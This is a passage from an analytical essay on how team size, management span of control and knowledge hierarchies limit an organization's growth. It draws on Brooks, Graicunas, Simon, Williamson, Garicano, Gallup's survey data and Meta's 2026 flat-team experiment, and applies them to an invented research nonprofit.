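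They found a bias in each method. Sornette's method left out results that did not differ clearly from zero, which removed many small slopes and inflated the average. Scholtes's method included each project's first days on GitHub, when a few founders may upload code they wrote earlier. Those uploads make a tiny team look enormously productive, so any later growth seems to reduce productivity. The two sides' estimates of the share of projects with superlinear output initially differed by 99 percentage points. Correcting both methods and applying them to all the projects reduced the gap to 49 points, leaving about half of it unexplained.

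The software that extracts data from project records can also affect the results. *Oops!...I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated three influential studies of software development with four different extraction tools. The conclusions of two studies held with every tool, but the overall conclusion of the third changed depending on the tool. Gote and colleagues used one of the four tools, git2net, so their exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

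Industrial data are also inconclusive. According to Gut and Goldman, Lavazza and colleagues analysed commercial projects and in most cases could not tell with statistical confidence whether productivity rose or fell with size.

### From output per member to total output

Even if Gote and colleagues are right, larger teams still produce more in total. If a team of ten produces 10 units and then doubles in size, each member's output falls from 1 unit to between 0.70 and 0.78. The twenty together produce between 14 and 15.6 units, about 40% to 56% more than the original ten. Even with the steepest decline that Scholtes and colleagues found, 45% per team member, doubling a team would raise its total output by about 10%.

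In Gote's model, output per member is proportional to *n*^*b*, where *n* is the number of members and the estimates of *b* range from −0.52 to −0.36. Total output is therefore proportional to *n*^(1 + *b*), so one more person adds (1 + *b*) times the average member's output, or between 48% and 64% of it. This marginal product would be negative only if *b* were below −1, and all of the estimates are above that.

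None of this tests Brooks's law. The GitHub studies compare larger and smaller teams without recording which projects were late, and they do not separate the first months after someone joins from later years. A test would have to compare late projects that added people with equally late projects that didn't, a comparison McConnell found missing in 1999.

If the GitHub estimates applied to the invented organization, growing from 20 to 26 people would raise total output by 13% to 18%, so the six newcomers would add roughly as much as three existing members produce.

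## How many people one manager can supervise

Dividing twenty people into four teams means that most pairs of them no longer have to keep in touch, but it only works if each lead can keep up with a whole team. For decades before Brooks ran a software project, management writers had argued about how large such a team could be, and many settled on five or six.

### From the army to the office

General Sir Ian Hamilton gave an early version of the rule in *The Soul and Body of an Army* (1921). He thought an average person could effectively direct three to six others. The number should be closest to three at the top of an army, where each subordinate has a lot of responsibility, and closest to six in the infantry.

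Lyndall Urwick, a British management consultant and former army officer, brought the rule into business. In his version, nobody can directly supervise more than five, or at most six, people "whose work interlocks". People who quote the rule often leave out that last condition, which matters more than the number. The limit doesn't apply to a regional manager with twelve shops that never deal with one another.

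Hamilton and Urwick generalized from experience. V. A. Graicunas, an engineer and consultant, tried to give the rule a mathematical basis in *Relationship in Organization* (1933).

### Graicunas's count

Graicunas counted every relationship a manager might have to keep in mind, including those between subordinates and those that arise only in groups, whereas Brooks counted only pairs of workers.

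By Graicunas's count, a manager and two direct reports, say Ana and Ben, have six relationships among them. Two are the manager's relationships with each report alone. Two more are Ana's relationship with Ben and Ben's with Ana, which Graicunas counted separately because the two may see each other differently. The last two arise when the manager talks to Ana while Ben is in the room, or to Ben while Ana is, because people behave differently in front of a colleague.

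For *n* direct reports, the three kinds are:

- direct single relationships: *n*
- cross relationships between subordinates: *n*(*n* − 1)
- direct group relationships: *n*(2^(*n* − 1) − 1)

The third formula starts with the person the manager is mainly dealing with, who can be any of the *n*. Each of the other *n* − 1 is either present or absent, which gives 2^(*n* − 1) combinations. Subtracting one removes the case where nobody else is there. The three kinds add up to

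*n*(2^(*n* − 1) + *n* − 1)

| Direct reports | Single | Cross | Group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

In Graicunas's count of the relationships a manager has to supervise, adding a fifth direct report more than doubles the total, and with eight reports almost all of the relationships involve groups. Graicunas thought this explained why experienced officers and executives directly supervised so few people.

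### Possible relationships and actual time

The arithmetic is right, but it is a poor guide to a manager's week because most of the combinations never come up. A manager with twelve reports who divided their working time equally among all 24,708 relationships would have less than five minutes a year for each, yet many managers with twelve reports do their jobs well. One team meeting also deals with many of these relationships at once. The total also depends on how relationships are counted. If each group and each pair counts only once, five reports produce 41 relationships instead of 100.

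A time budget is more useful. If a manager keeps a share *w* of the year for their own work and each report takes a share *h*, the largest workable span is

(1 − *w*)/*h*

rounded down. In the invented organization *h* is 0.15, so a lead who did nothing but supervise could manage six researchers. Going from four researchers to five raises the lead's supervision time from 0.60 to 0.75 of a year, an increase of 25%. Graicunas's total rises by 127%.

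Urwick's condition about interlocking work makes sense on this view. If each report takes 10% of a manager's time and they all work separately, the manager can supervise ten. But if their work affects each other's and the manager has to settle the conflicts, each pair of reports might take another 2%. Six reports form 15 pairs and use 90% of the manager's time, while seven form 21 pairs and would need 112%. The limit therefore falls from ten to six, which matches Urwick's number only because of the percentages assumed here. This result requires counting only pairs, not Graicunas's thousands of groups.

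### Simon's objection

The political scientist Herbert Simon criticized the rule in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946). He complained that the management principles of the day were like proverbs, because almost every one had an equally plausible opposite. Experts advised keeping both spans narrow and the number of levels low, which a large organization can't do.

An organization with 64 researchers would need 21 managers on three levels if each manager had four direct reports (16 leads, 4 people to manage the leads, and a director). With eight reports each, it would need 9 managers on two levels (8 leads and a director). The narrower span adds 12 salaries and slows down anything that has to go through the hierarchy. If two researchers at opposite ends of the organization need a decision from a boss they share, the question has to go up three levels instead of two, and the answer has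 to come back down the same way.

Simon argued that both wide and narrow spans had disadvantages, and that the people recommending three, five or eleven subordinates had never explained how they weighed them. Urwick replied in *Harvard Business Review* in 1956 that critics had ignored his condition that the subordinates' work interlocks. This was fair, but it didn't answer Simon's question about what the best span is.

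Organizations can ease the trade-off by letting people bypass the hierarchy. Henri Fayol, a French mining executive, suggested decades earlier that employees in different branches should deal with each other directly, as long as their superiors agreed. Most research groups already work this way, so an extra layer of management probably hurts them less than Simon's argument implies.

### What gets lost between layers

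Extra layers may also change what people at the bottom do. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Oliver Williamson built a model in which each layer carries out only part of what the layer above intended, which he called control loss. One of his illustrations was an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person copied the previous person's drawing and an owl became a recognizable cat after eighteen copies.

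In the model, every manager has *s* direct reports, and each step down the hierarchy preserves a fraction *α* of what the leader wants. With *t* steps between the leader and the workers, there are *s*^*t* workers, and each does *α*^*t* of what the leader wants, so useful output is proportional to (*αs*)^*t*. If *αs* is above 1, output grows with each added step, but the wage bill grows faster, roughly in proportion to *s*^*t*.

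In an example with invented numbers, every manager has five reports, 90% of the leader's intention survives each step down the hierarchy, and everyone earns the same salary (Williamson assumed that pay rises towards the top). A worker who did exactly what the leader wanted would produce output worth two salaries.

| Levels | Workers | Total staff | Output, in salaries | Surplus, in salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
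| 2 | 5 | 6 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 25 | 31 | 40.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 125 | 156 | 182.3 | 26.3 |
| 5 | 625 | 781 | 820.1 | 39.1 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 3,906 | 3,690.6 | −215.4 |

The best size is 781 people on five levels. A sixth level would still more than quadruple output, but the organization would lose money.

The result is extremely sensitive to *α*. If 95% of the intention survives each step instead of 90%, the best size becomes nine levels and 488,281 people. Nobody can measure *α* to within five percentage points, so the model can help explain why a size limit might exist, but it is little use for estimating that limit. Wider spans also raise the limit. With ten reports per manager instead of five and *α* still at 0.9, the best size is 111,111 people, although managers with ten reports would probably pass on instructions less faithfully.

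Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz replied to Williamson in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978) by asking what caused the loss he had assumed at each step. In their model, people choose how hard to work according to their pay and their chance of being caught slacking. If bosses check without warning, employees have a reason to work properly all the time, and so do the bosses, who are checked in the same way by their own superiors. Adding a layer at the top then doesn't reduce effort at the bottom. It also adds little cost per worker, because with five reports per manager, even an endless hierarchy needs only a quarter of a manager for each worker (1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 and so on). Control loss therefore doesn't limit the size of the firm when checks are unannounced, but it may when employees know the checks are coming.

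Calvo and Wellisz's theory deals with laziness better than with misunderstanding. Surprise inspections can discourage slacking, but they wouldn't have helped Bartlett's volunteers much, because the volunteers weren't slacking when their successive copies of a drawing turned an owl into a cat.

Staffan Canbäck's Brunel University dissertation, *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (2002), tested Williamson's wider theory of bureaucratic failure, which includes distorted communication, weak incentives and managers who become insulated from outside pressure. Using data on 784 large US manufacturers, it found that these failures increased with size and were associated with slower growth and lower profitability. Economies of scale offset these effects, so large firms as a group did not perform clearly better or worse than smaller ones. The data compare different firms at about the same time, which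 makes it hard to show that size caused the failures. All the firms were also far larger than AI safety groups.

A nonprofit of twenty people has at most two steps, from director to leads and from leads to researchers. If each step preserves 90% of the director's intention, 81% reaches the researchers. Counting the other 19% as a loss assumes the director is right, but a researcher who departs from the plan in a new field may have noticed something the director missed. Control loss is therefore a weak reason for such a group to stay small, and the limit on the leads' time is a much stronger one.

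### What makes a span workable

The sociologist Joan Woodward's study of about 100 manufacturing firms in south Essex in the 1950s provides some of the best evidence that no single number fits all kinds of work. The average first-line supervisor supervised about 23 people in firms that made goods singly or in small batches, 48 in mass production and 15 in continuous processes such as chemicals. The more successful firms tended to be near the middle of the range for their type of production. On an assembly line, many people do similar jobs and the line sets the pace, so a supervisor who understands one job understands most of them. By contrast, a research lead whose four researchers work on different questions has to keep up with the literature on each one.

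Subordinates' skill can raise or lower the number of people one manager can supervise. A capable subordinate needs less explanation, and economists have theories in which the span depends on how often people need help. But organizations often give their most capable people the hardest and least predictable work. A senior researcher may need a lead's attention less often than a beginner but need a whole afternoon of it each time.

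The span also depends on how easily the manager can tell whether someone is doing well. A sales manager can look at the monthly figures and talk only to the people whose numbers are down. In research, a month without results may mean someone is stuck or the problem is hard, and the lead often has to go through the experiments to find out which. Nobody else can easily do this checking where the field lacks agreed standards.

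Supervising each person takes more time at a distance, because a manager who shares an office with the team learns a lot without arranging meetings. Managers also differ in how much of their own work they have to do. This may be the most important factor for a research lead, who is usually also one of the group's best researchers.

### Wider spans and how well people perform

American companies have moved towards wider spans since the 1980s, at least near the top. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2006) examined job descriptions and reporting lines at more than 300 large US firms. Between 1986 and the late 1990s, the number of people reporting directly to the chief executive nearly doubled from about four, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell. The typical chief executive's span therefore went from within Hamilton's range to above it. This shows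 that wider spans were possible, but not that they improved the firms' performance.

In *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* (2001), Jody Hoffer Gittell studied how staff prepared planes for departure at nine sites belonging to four US airlines. Gate agents, baggage handlers and other staff coordinated better where each supervisor had fewer people, and better coordination was associated with better results on measures such as delays and lost bags. Supervisors with small groups had time to work alongside their staff and coach them. However, nine sites is a small sample, and Southwest Airlines, which was known for having few staff per supervisor, also differed from its competitors in how it hired and treated people.

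Doran and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of the Manager's Span of Control on Leadership and Performance*, studied much wider spans in nursing units at seven Canadian hospitals, where one manager often had dozens of staff. For every ten extra people reporting to a manager, staff turnover was about 1.6% higher. Good leadership also improved nurses' job satisfaction less where spans were wide.

All of these comparisons share the weakness that organizations don't assign spans at random. A sensible director gives more people to a better manager or to one whose team needs less help, which would make wide spans look less harmful than they are. But a struggling organization might leave managers with too many people because it can't afford more managers, which would make wide spans look worse than they are.

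### Gallup's figures

The most recent large survey of American managers' spans of control is by Gallup, a polling and consulting company. Harter reports in *Span of Control* that the average manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50% more than in 2013. Newspapers used these figures, published in January 2026, as evidence that companies were removing middle managers.

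The median, however, has stayed at about five or six reports, so the typical manager's job has changed less than the rising average suggests. Two-thirds of managers have fewer than ten reports and only 13% have 25 or more, but those very large teams pull up the average. Their share rose by two percentage points between 2024 and 2025, which accounts for much of the increase in the average over that period.

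The typical employee may be on a larger team than the typical manager leads, because a few large teams can contain most of the people in a survey. If three managers have 5, 5 and 26 reports, the median span is 5 and the mean is 12, but 26 of the 36 employees share a manager with 25 other people.

Nearly all the managers (97%) also did some of the same kind of work as their teams, and the median manager spent 40% of their time on it. Managers who spent more than 40% scored lower than other managers on engagement, Gallup's measure of how involved people are in their work, and their engagement fell further as their teams grew. Nearly half of them had fewer than five reports. Harter also found that adding reports had little effect on the engagement of on-site managers but could lower it for remote or hybrid managers.

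If the four leads in the invented organization each spent 40% of their time on their own research, they would have just enough time left to supervise the current 16 researchers, and none for a new hire.

Gallup concludes that the manager's talent matters more than the number of direct reports, and it also emphasizes weekly feedback. Of employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week, about seven in ten were engaged, whatever the size of their team, compared with one in four of the rest. But the same employees rated both the feedback and their own engagement, and someone who already likes the job may well find a conversation with the boss more meaningful. Gallup also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells tools for selecting and training managers, which the article recommends.

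*The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2015) analysed output records from a large service company and found that replacing one of the worst 10% of bosses with one of the best 10% raised a team's output by more than adding a tenth worker to a team of nine. This doesn't mean that a boss who is good with a team of that size would be equally good with 25 people.

### Fifty engineers per manager at Meta

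In March 2026, Meta created an engineering unit called Applied AI to help improve its models. Each manager would have up to 50 employees, according to a memo obtained by the Wall Street Journal and described in The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*. In *Meta’s new AI team has 50 engineers per boss*, Zillman (2026) notes that this was double the ratio usually seen as the outer limit. André Spicer, a professor of organizational behaviour, told her that it would "end in tragedy".

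Spicer thought flat structures worked best among experts such as software engineers and academics, who coordinate with their peers and follow professional norms. Even there, he expected managers to be overwhelmed, junior staff to go unnoticed, and the loudest people to get most of the attention. He also said that large flat teams tend to form makeshift hierarchies, and that research supports having about seven people per manager.

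A manager who spent an entire 40-hour week on 50 reports would have 48 minutes for each person. Harter recommends a weekly conversation of 15 to 30 minutes with each employee, which would take 12.5 to 25 hours. That is possible, but a manager who also spent 40% of the week on engineering would have 24 hours left, which is too little for 30 minutes with everyone.

Meta had reasons to think its managers would have less to do. Its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, championed large teams with almost no managers, according to Hindustan Times' *Meet Mark Zuckerberg’s Right-Hand Man Who’s Unleashing AI at Meta*. He expected AI agents to do most of the work while employees directed and reviewed them. Spicer agreed that AI might take over some of middle managers' work, such as allocating tasks and counselling staff. He added that office computers had led companies to cut middle managers in the 1980s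 and 1990s, but that the cuts didn't last.

Meta began to pull back within about three months. In June, Bosworth wrote that Meta would aim to limit managers to roughly 20 direct reports (Financial Express, *‘We did an atrocious job’*, drawing on WIRED). The same month, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the company would scale back the widening of managers' responsibilities (Reuters, *Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift, says CEO Mark Zuckerberg*). By September, Meta was asking some people in Applied AI whether they would like to become managers again, according to a Business Insider report cited in Tronco (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*. Business Insider cited four people familiar with the matter and said the move was voluntary.

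Too much else happened at the same time to conclude that 50 reports per manager were too many and 20 are about right. In May, Meta laid off about 8,000 people, with managers disproportionately affected, and moved 7,000 others into AI work. Tronco writes that all 7,000 went to Applied AI, whereas Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) mentions several new groups. Some of those who moved had been managers. Employees complained that the work was repetitive, and one called the unit "a gulag", according to Financial Express. Others objected to Meta recording their keystrokes to train AI. These employees might well have been miserable even if each manager had only seven reports.

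Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, summarizes a Reuters investigation which found that Meta's leaders had decided to cut team sizes by 60% before Zuckerberg changed his mind. The reports describe "up to" 50 people per manager but don't give the average Meta reached, and none compares the output of teams with wider and narrower spans.

The case is better evidence about what Meta's leaders came to believe. They had strong financial reasons to make the flat structure work, yet Bosworth and Zuckerberg both agreed to reduce the number of people per manager, and Bosworth admitted that the company had disrupted a management structure that gave people stability. They didn't abandon flatness entirely. TechRadar's *Meta is begging some employees to step up and become managers again* points out that the request for new managers seems to affect only Applied AI, and a limit of 20 is still more than three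 times Gallup's median.

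## Experts who handle the problems others cannot solve

Meta's plan to give each manager up to fifty engineers could work only if those engineers rarely needed their manager. The economist Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) bases a theory of organizations on how often people need help. In his model, firms need a hierarchy even though everyone works hard and passes on instructions accurately, because learning takes effort and experts have limited time.

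### Who should learn what

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) set out a simplified version with two levels in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. Each worker faces a steady stream of problems and produces output only when someone solves them. Anyone can learn to solve any kind of problem, but learning each kind has a cost. Workers therefore learn to solve some kinds and take the rest to an expert, who produces nothing directly and spends a fixed amount of time on each question.

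Workers should learn to solve the problems that come up most often. Suppose visitors to a library ask where the toilets are forty times a day and ask about medieval land deeds once a month. If the desk assistant knew only about land deeds and sent everyone else to the archivist, the archivist would do little but give directions. Nearly all of that time would be saved if the assistant knew where the toilets were and the archivist knew about land deeds. Economists call this arrangement, in which workers handle common problems and pass rare ones to experts, management by exception.

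How much workers should learn depends on what an expert's time costs. Suppose a lead's time costs $200,000 a year, and answering a question about every problem a researcher meets in a year would take the lead a fifth of a year, or $40,000 worth of time. A kind of problem that makes up 5% of the researcher's problems then uses $2,000 of the lead's time each year, so the researcher should learn to solve it if learning costs less than that. A kind that makes up 0.1% uses only $40, so the researcher should probably just ask.

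### The number of workers one expert can support

Let *F* be the share of problems that workers solve alone, and *h* the share of an expert's year that one worker would use by asking about everything. A worker asks about only 1 − *F* of the problems, and so uses *h*(1 − *F*) of the expert's year. Dividing one year by this amount gives the number of workers an expert can support:

1/(*h*(1 − *F*))

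For the invented organization, assume that *h* is 0.2 and *F* is 0.25. If a researcher meets 100 problems a year, each question takes about half a day of a lead's time. The researcher solves 25 problems alone and asks a lead about the other 75, which takes 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 of the lead's year, the same supervision time as before. One lead can therefore support 6.7 researchers, and four leads can support about 27 (26 if everyone is to get all the help they need).

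| Share solved alone (*F*) | Lead-years per researcher | Researchers per lead | Four leads, full-time | Four leads, each keeping a quarter of the year for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 5.6 | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 6.7 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 50.0 | 200.0 | 150.0 |

Each equal gain in independence lets a lead support more additional researchers than the last. Raising *F* from 0.25 to 0.50 adds about three, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.75 adds ten. The bottom row is too optimistic, though, because people take up some of a manager's time even when they have no questions. If a lead also talks with each researcher for half an hour a week, and the researchers solve 90% of their own problems, the lead could support 31 of them instead of 50.

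A director could use the formula to argue for hiring fewer, more independent researchers. They cost more and are harder to find, and some could be leads themselves. But a lead who supports ten of them gets more done than one who supports six or seven beginners, even if each researcher produces the same amount.

Taking up a new research question has the opposite effect, because researchers can solve fewer problems alone and leads need longer to answer. If *F* fell to 0.10 and *h* rose to 0.3, each researcher would need 0.27 of a lead's year, so a lead could support only 3.7 researchers. The four leads would have time for 14 researchers, fewer than the 16 they already have, so a change of direction can overload a group even if it hires no one.

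The formula describes a size limit and leaves out the extra teaching that newcomers need in their first year, which the model includes separately as a cost of learning.

Larger organizations have experts above the experts. *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) uses a version of the model in which managers spend *h* on every problem that reaches them, including those they can't solve and pass on. Suppose the four leads can solve 60 of each researcher's 75 questions and send the other 15 to a director. Each researcher then uses 0.03 of the director's year, so even a director who did nothing else could support only 33 researchers. A fifth lead would raise the number of researchers the leads can support to 33 as well, but a sixth would not allow the group to grow further unless the leads learned to solve more questions without the director.

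### Tests in law offices and factories

Law offices are a good place to test the theory because junior lawyers handle routine documents and partners handle harder questions. Garicano and Hubbard used confidential data on thousands of offices from the 1992 US Census of Services in *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*. Caliendo and colleagues summarize related work in which Garicano and Hubbard found that offices in larger markets have more associates per partner. A plausible reason is that a partner in a big city can specialize in one field and still find enough work to keep several associates busy.

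In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard later estimated that organizing lawyers hierarchically raises their output by at least 30%. They got this estimate by fitting a version of the model to lawyers' earnings and working arrangements, not by observing the same offices with and without a hierarchy, so its accuracy depends on the model's.

Caliendo and colleagues studied most French manufacturing firms between 2002 and 2007. They sorted employees by occupation into at most four layers: owners who draw a wage, senior managers, supervisors, and a bottom layer of clerks and manual workers. They measured knowledge by wages.

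The theory predicts that when a growing firm adds a new top layer, average wages in the existing layers fall, because the rare problems go to the new layer and everyone below needs to know less. If a firm grows without adding a layer, its managers can support more people only if those people ask fewer questions, so knowledge and wages should rise in every layer.

The French data fit both predictions, and the pattern reversed when firms shrank. Firms that added a layer lowered average wages mainly by changing who worked in each layer, for instance by hiring less experienced people, not by cutting anyone's pay. Firms that grew without a new layer hired people with more formal education, especially at the bottom.

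This is good evidence that firms reorganize in the way the theory describes, although Caliendo and colleagues did not set out to show that adding a layer causes the changes. Wages are also an imperfect measure of knowledge because they partly reflect bargaining and local labour markets. If the pattern carried over to research, a nonprofit that appointed a research director above its leads could hire less experienced researchers. Without that extra layer, it would need researchers who are more independent in order to grow.

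### Looking things up and asking someone

A worker who gets stuck can look up the answer or ask an expert, and new technology may make either easier. Bloom and colleagues illustrate the difference with nurses and ambassadors. Nurses with good diagnostic information can treat many patients without calling a doctor. Ambassadors once decided on war and peace themselves because messages home took so long, but now they can ask their ministers.

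In the model, making answers easier to find raises *F*, so experts can support more people. Making it easier to ask an expert lowers *h*, but workers then learn less and ask more. Each question takes less of the expert's time, but there are more questions, so the expert may end up supporting more people or fewer.

Bloom and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. They interviewed plant managers by telephone in 2006 and matched the answers to records of each firm's software. Shared company databases and computer-aided design and manufacturing tools made information easier to get, while internal networks made it easier for people to communicate.

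Plant managers had more freedom from headquarters in firms with the databases and less in firms with the networks. Where workers used the design and manufacturing tools, they had more say over their tasks and their plant managers had more direct reports. The networks had no clear effect on the number of direct reports, which is consistent with the theory. The opposite effects on plant managers' freedom are the most convincing evidence, because it is hard to think of another reason why two kinds of software that firms often buy together would differ in this way.

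The result on managers' spans is much weaker. Bloom and colleagues calculate that if the use of design and manufacturing tools rose by 60%, the number of people reporting to a plant manager would rise by only 0.4%, partly because few firms had the tools to begin with. To try to separate cause from correlation for the databases, they used each firm's distance from the German town where SAP, the leading supplier, has its headquarters, since firms further away were less likely to buy one. They had nothing similar for the design tools, so the finding about spans remains a correlation.

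### AI as adviser and as worker

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to a model of this kind. An AI system that can work by itself but knows no more than an ordinary worker takes over routine work and moves people into expert roles. If the system knows as much as a top expert, it moves people into routine work and answers their questions. AI that can work by itself mostly benefits the most knowledgeable people, whereas AI that can only advise mostly benefits the least knowledgeable.

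Their model covers a whole economy in which people move between jobs. For a single research group, the span formula is simpler. Suppose an AI assistant correctly answers 25 of the 75 questions that a researcher would have taken to a lead. The lead then handles 50, as if *F* had risen to 0.50, and can support ten researchers.

Wrong answers reduce this benefit. If the researcher believes one, the lead may later spend two days fixing the resulting mistakes, when answering the original question would have taken half a day. At that rate, the assistant saves the lead no time once a quarter of its answers are wrong.

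AI that does the work, by contrast, can increase how much of a lead's time each researcher needs. Suppose researchers use AI agents to get through three times as many problems, and still take three quarters of them to a lead. Each researcher now needs 0.45 of a lead's year, so the four leads can support only about nine researchers. Those nine handle roughly as many problems as 27 did before. The group saves eighteen salaries but gets no more done, because its leads were already working at capacity.

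Most cases will probably fall between these two. Suppose a lead spends 0.10 of a year answering each researcher's questions and 0.05 checking their results. AI halves the number of questions and triples the number of results, and the lead checks each result as carefully as before. Each researcher then needs 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 of a lead's year, so a lead can support five researchers instead of 6.7. Few directors would object to the narrower span, because twenty researchers would produce as much as sixty did before.

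### When output grows faster than review

The best evidence on checking comes from a software company, where colleagues normally review a developer's code changes before they become part of the product. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of changes they completed each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

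The company reached its target in the tenth month. Compared with early 2025, the total number of proposed changes had grown 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes for each reviewer. Over the period, review changed in several ways:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
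| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an automated reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |

Together, these figures imply that the number of changes no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number that drew a written comment rose by about two thirds, or only a tenth more per reviewer. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Careful review seems to have been much like expert time in the model, with a fairly fixed amount available from each person. The company dealt with the shortage by automating checks and accepting less thorough ones.

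This didn't obviously damage the product. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed low, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures can't detect faults that take months to appear or code that becomes harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on coding tools. The reviewers included ordinary colleagues as well as senior staff, so the study doesn't directly measure the load on experts.

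Other studies differ on whether AI-written code takes more effort to review. At this company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval, with slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code. It also cites a Google study in which developers used machine-generated edits to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments, so AI can take over some of the work that follows a review.

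A research lead faces a harder version of the same choice. It is clear whether software runs, and a company can usually reverse a bad change, but a mistaken research result may go unnoticed until another group has spent months building on it. If AI lets researchers bring a lead three times as many results, skimming them will look like a productivity gain for a long time.

### When nobody above knows the answer

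In the two-level model, the expert can solve every problem that the workers can't. This assumption is reasonable for a plant manager and perhaps for a law partner, but research leads often don't know the answer either, especially in a preparadigmatic field.

A lead who can't solve a problem still spends time on it. Suppose the leads in the invented organization solve only 30 of each researcher's 75 questions, and there is no director to take the rest. They still spend 0.15 of a year on each researcher, so the formula still gives 6.7 researchers per lead. But the leads now spend more than a day for each question they solve, instead of half a day, and 45 of every 100 problems remain unsolved. The formula gives the number of people who can ask for help but doesn't measure how many will get it.

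A lead who doesn't know the answer may still be useful. She might recognize that a problem isn't worth solving, or suggest an experiment that would avoid it. The model leaves out this kind of judgement because in it problems arrive and somebody has to deal with them, whereas choosing the problems is a large part of the job in research.

The model also assumes that workers know when they are stuck. A new researcher who has misread a result won't ask about it, and so will look independent. If a lead must also check the problems researchers think they have solved, and each check takes as long as a question, she spends *h* on every problem and can support 1/*h* researchers, or five in this example, whatever *F* is. Greater independence among researchers then helps her only if she can trust them to notice their own mistakes, or if checking is much quicker than solving.

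### When knowledge cannot be ranked

In the model, all problems fall in a single order from most to least common, and people higher in the organization can solve everything that those below them can, and more. Expertise in real research groups is less neatly ranked. A junior researcher may know a new programming library better than any of the leads, and a lead who is excellent at mathematics may be of little help with a training run that keeps crashing.

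*The Turing Valley* (2024) drops the assumption that people and AI can be ranked on a single scale of knowledge, since each can solve some problems that the other can't. A hierarchy can still be useful, because one side can try each problem first and pass on only what it fails to solve, and because together they may solve problems that neither could solve alone. In this model, computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so human time still limits how many of these partnerships can form.

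Bloom and colleagues note that a hierarchy makes sense only when it is hard to match problems with the right specialist. Someone with a faulty socket, for example, calls an electrician rather than trying a general handyman first. In a group of twenty, everyone knows who understands what, so many questions can go straight to a colleague, which takes up that colleague's time instead of a lead's.

Specialization also makes the leads' total time a misleading measure of how many researchers they can support. The 16 researchers need 2.4 lead-years of help, which four leads can provide if any of them can answer any question. But suppose half of the questions concern interpretability, and only one lead knows the subject. She would be overloaded, needing 1.2 years to answer a year's questions, while the other three would have 1.8 lead-years to spare. The group could support only 13 researchers without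 overloading her, and another lead would raise that number only if the new lead also knew interpretability.

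## Managerial capacity and the rate of firm growth

A group whose leads have no time left can still grow if it finds another lead. Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) explains why a firm's management can grow, but only gradually. Many economists at the time instead treated management as fixed, so they expected a growing firm to eventually become too big for its managers.

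### Managers who have worked together

Penrose described a firm as "a collection of individuals who have experience working together". Managers need specific knowledge of the firm, as other staff do, but they also need to know one another. When a colleague promises work by Friday, a manager who has worked with her for three years knows whether to rely on that, while an excellent manager from another company would not. The firm can't buy this knowledge, because people acquire it only by working there.

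Experienced managers' limited time restricts how fast a firm can grow. During an expansion, they have to run the existing business, plan the new work and teach new managers how things work. Newcomers can't do the planning well because they don't know what the firm is good at. A firm can hire people faster than its experienced managers can plan for and absorb them, but Penrose expected its efficiency to suffer.

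The limit rises once an expansion is complete, because the managers who planned it have time again and the people they trained have become experienced managers themselves. The firm can then take on a larger expansion than the last one, and Penrose saw no reason for the process to stop at any particular size. A firm of 30 people might fail if it tried to reach 300 in a year, but it might reach that size comfortably in fifteen years by growing by a sixth each year.

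The theory also includes a motive for growth. *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory* (Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson, 2007) explains that Penrose thought firms never fully used their resources. She imagined managers thinking, "there ought to be some way in which I can use that". She distinguished the imagination needed to notice an opportunity from the practical ability to carry out an expansion, and a firm needs both to grow. She assumed that the outside world would always offer enough opportunities, which was more reasonable for the manufacturers she studied in the 1950s than for most firms since.

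### Hiring costs that rise with speed

The economist Robin Marris took up Penrose's idea in 1964, and it became known as the Penrose effect. Hirofumi Uzawa turned it into an equation in 1969. In his model, a firm that wants its productive capacity to grow at a rate *g* has to spend *φ*(*g*) for each unit of capacity it already has. Doubling the growth rate more than doubles this cost. Economists use adjustment-cost models like this one for machines as well as people.

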